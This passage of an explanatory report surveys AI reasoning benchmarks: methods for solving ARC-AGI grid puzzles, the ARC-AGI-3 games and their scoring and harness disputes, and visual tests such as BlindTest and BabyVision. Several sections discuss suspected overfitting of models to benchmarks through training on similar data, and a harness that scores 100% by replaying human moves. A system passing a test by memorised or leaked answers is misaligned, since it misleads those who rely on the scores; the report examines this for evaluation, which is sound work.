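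Real candidates are not independent, because a model that misreads a puzzle once will probably misread it again. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-twenty chance of being right on half of the puzzles and no chance on the rest, because the model never produces the right rule for them. The average success rate is then one in forty. If that rate applied to every puzzle, 100 candidates would include a right one 92% of the time. Here they do so just under 50% of the time, and adding more candidates cannot raise the figure above 50%.

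A program can pass the check by fitting the examples and still be wrong. In the red and blue puzzle from the previous section, moving red two squares fits both demonstrations, and so does the correct rule, which is to move red until it touches blue. If ten of the 100 candidates use the two-square rule and five use the touching rule, all 15 pass the check. A majority vote among them then submits the wrong grid first, and the solver earns credit only because it is allowed a second attempt.

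Running a program at least shows exactly whether it fits the demonstrations, but there is no equally exact test for reasoning in words. ARC Prize pointed out that another model has to judge whether the reasoning is good, and that this model may make mistakes on unfamiliar material.

This kind of search can work without a language model. According to ARC Prize, programs that simply enumerated possible solutions scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years before o3. A language model mainly helps by proposing likelier candidates, so the search has to test fewer of them.

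### Test-time training

Training ordinarily ends before a model sees the test, but test-time training continues it on the puzzle the model is trying to solve. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

The software first makes practice puzzles from the demonstrations. It can hide the output of one demonstration pair and have the model predict it from the others, so three pairs make three puzzles. Rotating each puzzle to four orientations, with and without a mirror flip, makes 24, and swapping colours makes many more. The software adjusts the model's weights until the model does well on these puzzles, then runs the adjusted model on the test grid. It may also present the test grid in several orientations, rotate the answers back and choose the most common one.

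The red and blue puzzle shows why this helps. Rotating the first demonstration by a quarter turn produces the upward move that the test requires and the original demonstrations lack. The programmer who chose to include rotations supplied the assumption that the rule works the same way in every direction, so the model does not have to discover it. Chollet calls this kind of assumption a prior.

Test-time training has the same weakness as program search. The adjusted weights can reproduce all the demonstrations using the wrong rule, and because the rule is spread across the weights, nobody can read it to check whether it is right.

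### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, the solver proposes an answer, checks it and uses the result to revise the proposal, whereas in a plain search one failed candidate has no effect on the next. Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops the central theme of 2025. Jeremy Berman's solver improved rules that a language model had written in English, while another, by E. Pang, improved Python programs and saved reusable pieces in a library. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also trained the language model on its own search attempts, which improved its later proposals.

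A loop working on the red and blue puzzle might begin with the rule "move red two squares to the right". This reproduces the first demonstration but fails on the second, where the red shape should move down. The solver revises the rule to "move red two squares towards blue". Both demonstrations now match, so the loop has no mismatch left to correct and stops, even though the rule gives the wrong answer on the test grid.

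Loops can run outside a commercial model as well as within its reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) verified that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. Poetiq reported that its harness raised Opus 4.5's score to about 54%, at about $60 per task, roughly matching the harness's earlier result with Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues expected developers to eventually build general versions of such loops into their own systems.

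### Small networks and large ones

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, which suggests that better scores don't come mainly from bigger models. The network is built as a refinement loop that keeps a draft answer and a numerical set of working notes in memory. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then updates the draft using the notes. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

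The Tiny Recursive Model grew out of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters, arranged in a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a division its designers compared to the brain. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported 32% on the semi-private tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, and tested which parts of the system mattered by changing one at a time.

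HRM's two-module design mattered little. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it, the transformer, which is the standard design for language models, came within about five points of HRM. This is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's earlier comment that o3 had proved "architecture is everything", unless architecture means the whole way a system works on a problem.

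The loop around the network, which let it revise its answers, mattered much more. One revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested on only its first answer still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass.

HRM also depends on having trained on the demonstrations from the puzzles it will be tested on. It receives one input grid and a label for the puzzle, rather than seeing the puzzle's demonstrations together, and learns during training which transformation goes with each label. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose label is new to it. Training this way is fair because the test answers are left out. When the researchers removed all the other puzzles from training, HRM still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version,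 so most of its performance comes from test-time training. *How to Train Your HRM* starts from the same dependence and explores how to divide a limited budget among general training, training on the evaluation puzzles and training a separate specialised network for each puzzle.

How far this applies to the Tiny Recursive Model is less clear. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) noted that the model's original paper left unclear how much of the score came from the design, from computation during the test, or from assumptions specific to the puzzles.

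CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no earlier training. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of 76,000 parameters for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, looking for the most compact description of the grids. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are remarkable for such a small network, but CompressARC still fails most tasks, which fits Chollet's warning that preferring the simplest explanation would not be enough.

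Competition entries show the same thing at a larger scale. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%, using a language model of about 4 billion parameters, synthetic puzzles, test-time training and components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. Llama 4 Maverick, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, scored zero on the same kind of puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They replaced their earlier model, which wrote a grid one token at a time, with one that fills in a masked grid and repeatedly revises it.

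The 2026 winners had to run their systems on four chips with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. At the common rate of two bytes per parameter, that is room for at most 48 billion parameters, although compression can fit in more. Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% on the private tasks therefore came from a system far smaller than the largest language models. A general-purpose model that fits on those chips can also do well. ARC Prize lists Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, at 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

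These systems show that the puzzles don't require enormous networks, though size may still matter when the method stays the same. The smallest solvers sacrifice generality for their small size. HRM can't do anything with a puzzle until it has trained on it, and it can't answer questions in English.

### The knowledge-coverage claim

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task when the training data cover the subject well enough and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. Human reasoning, they wrote, is not tied to knowledge in this way. As evidence for their claim about models, they cited gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a perfect score at a world programming contest, and progress on ARC-AGI-2.

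The mechanisms above make the claim somewhat plausible, because grid puzzles meet their requirements. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check and problems that the model sometimes solves, while search and refinement loops need something to test candidates against.

Chollet and colleagues also found direct signs that the puzzles had entered training data. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. They concluded that models were now overfitting to the puzzles in a new way. A model can benefit without having memorised any hidden task, because the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. They could not say whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

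However, familiarity with the format cannot be the whole explanation. The o3 preview had trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the released o3's training data probably included some of them. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grids, colours and core knowledge, yet the released model scored about 3% on it. A defender of the claim could answer that o3's training covered the format but not combinations of several rules. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because coverage can be used to explain any score unless someone can measure it before seeing the scores.

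CompressARC, a different kind of exception, solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with no training data other than the puzzle it was solving. This does not refute the claim, which concerns reasoning models. But some of the puzzles evidently require no knowledge from prior training, only the assumptions that Liao and Gu built into the network.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim came in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, and used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from AI. If coverage means having practised closely similar tasks, Astra's result counts strongly against the claim. If it means having learned general ideas about games, grids and planning, the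 result is compatible with the claim, but the contrast with human reasoning weakens, because people also bring such ideas to a new game.

No one has tested the condition about feedback in a comparable way. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so a player can check its understanding by acting and seeing what happens. A fair test would need tasks that the model's training covers well but whose answers a program can't grade.

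## Games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best systems could already solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The new benchmark consists of small games that come with no rules and no stated goal, so a player can only learn by trying things. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. In November an AI system scored 100% for the first time. The rise came partly from better models and partly from software that let the models remember more of what they had already seen and thought.

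### The games

The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games made by human designers. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls may include up to five keys, an undo key and clicking on a square. The game moves on only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Like the grid puzzles, the games rely on core knowledge and avoid learned symbols, such as green for "go". They can also show things falling, bouncing or pursuing goals, which the still grids can't.

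The Foundation wanted to test four abilities: exploring, working out how the game behaves, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The grid puzzles mainly tested the ability to work out a rule, because they gave solvers the evidence and always had the same goal.

Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics (rules about how things behave). The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make sure that luck was not enough to beat a level, the developers tested the games with software that played at random, aiming for it to win no more than once in 10,000 tries. They made exceptions for tutorials, such as the first level of a game called ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries. They also compared each new game with the others, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was half as long as two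 separate solutions combined.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and 55 private ones for its offline competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The Foundation made them different because it believed models had overfitted to the grid puzzles.

### A first encounter with tu93

The games have four-character codes instead of titles, so that the names don't hint at what the games involve. One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that. A first-time player sees a coloured grid and knows which actions are available.

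A player naturally starts by pressing a key to see what changes. If only a small block moves, it is probably the player's piece. Pressing the other keys shows which way each one moves the block, and any squares it can't enter are probably walls. The player still has to guess the goal, perhaps by heading for something that stands out from the rest of the maze, and learns that the guess was right when a new level appears.

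With guards, the player has to run new experiments to find out what happens on contact and whether guards can be beaten. Patrols also make timing matter. They wait while the player thinks, but a square that is safe now may not be safe after the next move. When ARC Prize watched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play tu93 with coding tools, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 in the Foundation's tests finished all nine levels.

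A language model receives all this as text, with 4,096 colour codes for each frame.

### Scoring by number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to finish a level seen for the first time, compared with people. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. For each level that the AI finishes, the formula is:

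*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

The human baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level. If there are two middle values, the higher one is used. With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Without the squaring, 20 actions would earn 50%, and trying everything would be a better strategy than it is now.

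To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent in an official test once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, which would be 50 here. An agent that finishes on its 50th action scores 4%. The 1% case can't occur, because an agent that needs 100 actions is stopped first and scores nothing for that level or any later one.

An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which helps make up for a slow level in the same game. The technical report's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the report's explanation gives 115% as the maximum.

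Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the third, and fails the fourth. Its score for the game is:

*(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 25%*

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

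Some readers thought the rule exaggerated the gap between people and AI. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had chosen its measure to get a striking result. The baseline comes only from people who finished the level, so "humans score 100%" is true largely by definition. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The complaint is fair about the slogan, but the choice of measure can't explain AI scores below 1%.

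### Scores from March to December 2026

The Foundation changed the scoring rule on 14 April (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), so two sets of launch scores are in circulation. Until then, the baseline was the second-best human player on each level, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. Suppose four people finish a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 moves, and an AI takes 20. The AI scores 25% under the original rule, which uses 10 moves as the baseline, and 49% under the current rule, which uses 14.

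| Model | Original rule (March) | Current rule (April) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The March scores come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the April scores from the technical report. A more lenient rule can't lower a score, so something else must have changed for GPT-5.4.

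With scores this low, the models can't have got far beyond the tutorials. The public games have six to ten levels, so the first level is worth 1.8% to 4.8% of a game's score. If the hidden games are about as long, a model could score 0.5% overall by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in 10% to 28% of them.

All later scores use the current rule. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which reports on an analysis of 160 of their runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. The launch prompt had only mentioned that the whole reply would carry over, so the test changed slightly during the year.

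In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later the same month. In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and leaves it to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's features for managing long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

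OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News coverage widely compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made the same comparison and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still an eightfold rise in two months.

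The following scores are for the semi-private games. Most of the later figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Foundation's results table, last updated on 20 November, doesn't list the harness used for each score. Its entries for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the Provider Adapter scores that Faisal reports, so Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from an adapter too. The leading company depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters.

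Many smaller or cheaper models remain far behind, including some that are good at the grid puzzles. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 both scored about 61% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.8% and 10.1%, respectively, on the games.

### What models gain from a better memory

Sol's low score surprised OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. After reviewing Sol's attempts, OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness. One was that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

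The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. Level 6 of vc33, another public game, takes a person about 50 moves. A model that played it equally well would have lost the first frames of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Both runs used the same model and games, with nearly the same limit on conversation length. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of Astra, which makes it less of a concern that OpenAI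 sells the interface offering these settings and recommends it in the same article.

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The runs in the table differ only in effort, which varies by row, and harness, which varies by column.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
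| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. This may be because a model that has only its notes must work out the game again before every move, and extra reasoning helps it recover what it would otherwise have remembered. More effort also usually lowered the total cost, probably because a model that understands the game needs fewer moves.

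Astra did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possibility is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The "none" row is also relevant to OpenAI's explanation. With the adapter, Astra's score at that setting rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra produces no private reasoning there, the adapter has none to preserve, so most of the gain must come from how it handles the rest of the conversation. Lost reasoning may have been the main problem for Sol, but for Astra, losing track of earlier frames and moves seems to have mattered at least as much. Testing each part of the adapter separately would settle this.

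### Harnesses that do more than remember

Other teams changed how the model plays. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, which has a model write the game's rules as a computer program. The harness tests the program's predictions against the record of play, and the model revises the program when they are wrong. The model can then test plans in the program before making a real move. This suits the scoring rule because simulated moves don't count.

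Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.3% for the official harness and 38.3% for OpenAI's two settings. The model's weights were the same in all three cases, but the comparison is not fully controlled because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. In another test, they reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8, using Fable 5 for the reruns.

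NVIDIA's harness, AVO, enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level of the public games. TNW compares this with the model's official score of 30.2%, but that score comes from the harder hidden games, and a cleared level earns full marks only if the model uses few enough moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar result for a harness that developers already use for ordinary software. If that is right, a harness can help a great deal without being designed around the games.

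The teams reported these scores themselves. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that the ARC Prize Foundation can't vouch for scores on the public games. To show how little such scores can mean, the Foundation released its own harness, which gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

In an earlier test, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three public games, and the Foundation then ran it on all 25. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35 it scored 0% both with and without the harness. Neither game was among the three the harness was designed around, so unless the designers had come across the tr87 variant some other way, the harness transferred to one new game but not to the other. The Foundation nevertheless concluded that success on games a harness's designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen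 ones.

The offline competition tests purpose-built systems more strictly, because it uses hidden games. Tufa Labs won it in 2026 with 72.56%, Faisal reports. The team had also won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, but the two contests used different games, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Its 2025 entry used a small network that learned which moves would change the picture and then explored as widely as it could. By June 2026 the team had switched to a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code, according to ARC Prize. Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, won the 2026 paper prize with co-authors for a method that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code.

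### Which harness is the fair test

The Foundation's main argument for the standard harness is that if every model gets the same prompt and interface, a difference in scores should reflect the models. It also wants to exclude the ingenuity of the people who design harnesses, which reflects Chollet's old objection to crediting a system with skill that its developers supplied. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued at the launch that ordinary people can play the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI shouldn't need special help either.

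That is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for these games, but a much weaker one against a harness that only preserves what a model has already seen and thought. People keep their memories too, so a person who discovers on the third move that red squares are walls still knows it on the fourth. To give a human player the same handicap as Sol, the organisers would have had to erase the player's memory after every move, leaving only some recent frames, a list of moves and a few brief notes. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its own products, so the official test put Sol in conditions it had not been trained for.

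Defenders of the standard harness can reply that a model is free to write down whatever it needs, and that a capable agent should know what to record. Astra's 62.7% shows that a model can do this fairly well. But the standard harness makes note-taking part of the test for models, while the human testers could rely on their memories.

Each company's adapter works differently, and outsiders can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves, so a difference between two companies' scores may come from the adapters rather than the models. TNW also objects that the 99.9% score is for an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection seems less serious, since any developer can switch on the same features.

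ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they suit different comparisons. The standard harness is cleaner for comparing models with one another, while the adapter score is better for comparing a model with people because it removes a handicap that no human player had.

This also casts some doubt on the size of the original gap. In March the Foundation took the Duke result as clear evidence that the interface was not holding models back, but changing the harness later raised Astra's best score by 37 points on the same games. Nobody has published scores for the March models with their reasoning retained, so it is unknown how much they would have gained. They would probably still have done badly, since Sol, a much stronger model, reached only 38% on the easier public games even with its reasoning retained.

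### How Astra played

When it had to rely on notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so this is an ordered list of changes to two parts. Another note recorded where to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In wa30, Astra noted the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

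With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The benchmark caps the score for each level, so the overall score can't show a lead of this size. ARC Prize noticed that frontier models tend either to fail a game or, once they understand its mechanics, to play it about as efficiently as people do. Brute-force systems still need far more moves.

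These figures measure how much experience of a game Astra needed, which is close to what Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, but they don't measure how much thinking it did. Astra could reason at length before each move, whereas the human players had a time limit and earned a bonus for finishing games, not for using fewer moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

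Training on similar games may explain some of the progress in 2026. The Foundation excludes harnesses written for ARC-AGI-3 from its official scores, but it can't see what data companies train on. Guanghan Ning maintains a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

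ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have a narrow format with fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas.

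## Counting, line tracing and shape comparison

Models usually receive ARC-AGI's grids and game frames as text, so their failures on them are weak evidence about how well they see. In other tests, a vision-language model must count circles, follow a line or read a clock in a picture that contains everything needed to answer. The best models of 2024 and 2025 did badly on these tests. By July 2026 the leading model scored within four points of adults on BabyVision, the broadest of them, though it could also run code on the pictures. Models have become much better at reading clocks but are still well below human accuracy.

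### Touching circles and crossing lines

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test inspired by optometrists' eye exams. The researchers wanted to measure sight separately from knowledge, because models could answer many questions in existing image benchmarks without looking at the image. GPT-4o already did very well on ordinary eye charts, where each symbol stands alone, so they drew simple shapes that touch, cross or sit close together.

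Their benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks. The scores below are percentages, and the chance column shows what guessing would earn.

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 90.8 |
| How many times do two bent lines cross? | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 75.4 |
| Which letter of a word has a red oval around it? | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
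| How many circles overlap, as in the Olympic logo? | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 66.5 |
| The same with pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 77.7 |
| How many squares sit inside one another? | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| How many rows and columns does a grid have? | 4.5 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 74.3 |
| How many single-coloured routes join two subway stations? | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| Average | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 77.8 |

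The four models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged 58%, while the researchers expected people to score 100%. Some of the scores were no better than guessing. In the logo pictures, each number of circles from five to nine appears equally often, so Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored about the same by always giving the same number.

The models could count, however. When the researchers put more space between the circles, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose by 63 points. It had struggled to tell the shapes apart when their outlines crossed. Reasoning at length did not help with that. The better of two early reasoning models scored 71.6%, about the same as non-reasoning models.

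Nobody seems to have published BlindTest scores for 2026 models, so the 2024 figures don't show how well current models do on the test. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a hands-on comparison from June 2026, gives some indication. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, but their geometric reasoning was still only "on par with young children". BabyVision, which includes several tasks much like those in BlindTest, has newer scores.

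### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) aimed to test visual skills that people develop before or alongside language. They took question types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, picked about 100 example pictures, and searched the internet for similar ones. They kept 388 items from about 4,000 candidates. The questions average 26 words, and two independent experts had to agree on each answer. About two-thirds of the items require the solver to supply an answer instead of choosing from a list.

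The items fall into 22 types and four groups. An example from each group gives an idea of the level:

- Fine-grained discrimination: 49 tigers stand in a grid, and one of them differs slightly from the rest. The solver has to find it. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* shows this item among its examples.
- Visual tracking: winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The solver has to name the bin for each. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines where two of them crossed, and so swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.
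- Spatial perception: an arrow points at a solid structure, and the solver picks the picture that shows how it looks from that side. Gemini 3 Pro worked out the height of each column in words and chose the wrong view.
- Visual pattern recognition: an octagon made of eight coloured segments changes from one picture to the next, and the solver picks the picture that fills the gap in the series. Gemini 3 Pro followed the movement of the brown segments and missed the change that mattered.

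In January 2026, the best model on the test, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. On a short version, it scored about 20 points lower than typical six-year-olds.

| Group | Items | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 163 | 92.3% | 53.7% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
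| Spatial perception | 91 | 94.7% | 46.2% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Visual pattern recognition | 51 | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 17.0% |
| All | 388 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

The paper's table swaps Gemini 3 Pro's scores for discrimination and spatial perception. This report switches them back because the model's scores on the individual item types add up only that way.

Models did worst at counting the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional pile. Adults got every one right, while the best model scored 20.5%. On finding two identical figures among many similar ones, adults scored 80% and the best model 26.5%. The best model scores on mazes and tangled lines were 30.0% and 31.6%. Models did better when a pattern changed by a definite rule, such as a rotation, where ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 scored 70%.

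On one tracking task, which requires following curves through their crossings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, but most other models scored zero. The task has only nine items, so the exact percentages mean little, though it is still striking that so many models scored zero.

Larger size and extended reasoning each raised scores a little. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 17.4% with 32 billion parameters and 22.2% with 235 billion. A version of the larger model without extended reasoning scored 19.5%.

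### Answering by drawing

Chen and colleagues suspected that written answers might understate what models can do, so they adapted 280 of the items for image generators. The generator marks its answer on the original picture, for instance by circling the odd tiger or drawing a line through the maze. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the marks with a solution that people agreed on. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on 269 of the 280 pictures they checked.

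The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, compared with 9.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 4.8% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. Nano Banana Pro did best at finding the odd one out, with 35.4%. None of the three solved any mazes or connected any sets of tangled lines, the tasks where a pencil helps people most. Chen and colleagues describe the gains on visual tracking as promising, but the best score for that group of tasks was only 6.7%. These generators were different systems from the models that answered in words, so the results don't show that drawing is useless to a model.

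### BabyVision by July 2026

The gap in the ordinary version of BabyVision nearly closed within about six months. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot brand behind the Kimi K3 model, published these scores at K3's launch:

| Model | BabyVision, with Python |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

Fable 5 is 3.6 points below the adults. All five models could write and run Python code while answering, whereas Chen and colleagues used the companies' standard interfaces with default settings. Some of the rise from 49.7% therefore probably comes from the code, but the amount is unknown because there is no score for Fable 5 without code.

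Training may also account for some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues published BabyVision's pictures and answers, and many of the pictures were already on the internet. A company could collect more pictures of the same kind, as Chen and colleagues did when they assembled 1,400 extra items for training experiments. BabyVision has no hidden test set like ARC-AGI's that could show whether the new skill carries over to unpublished pictures.

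### Analogue clocks

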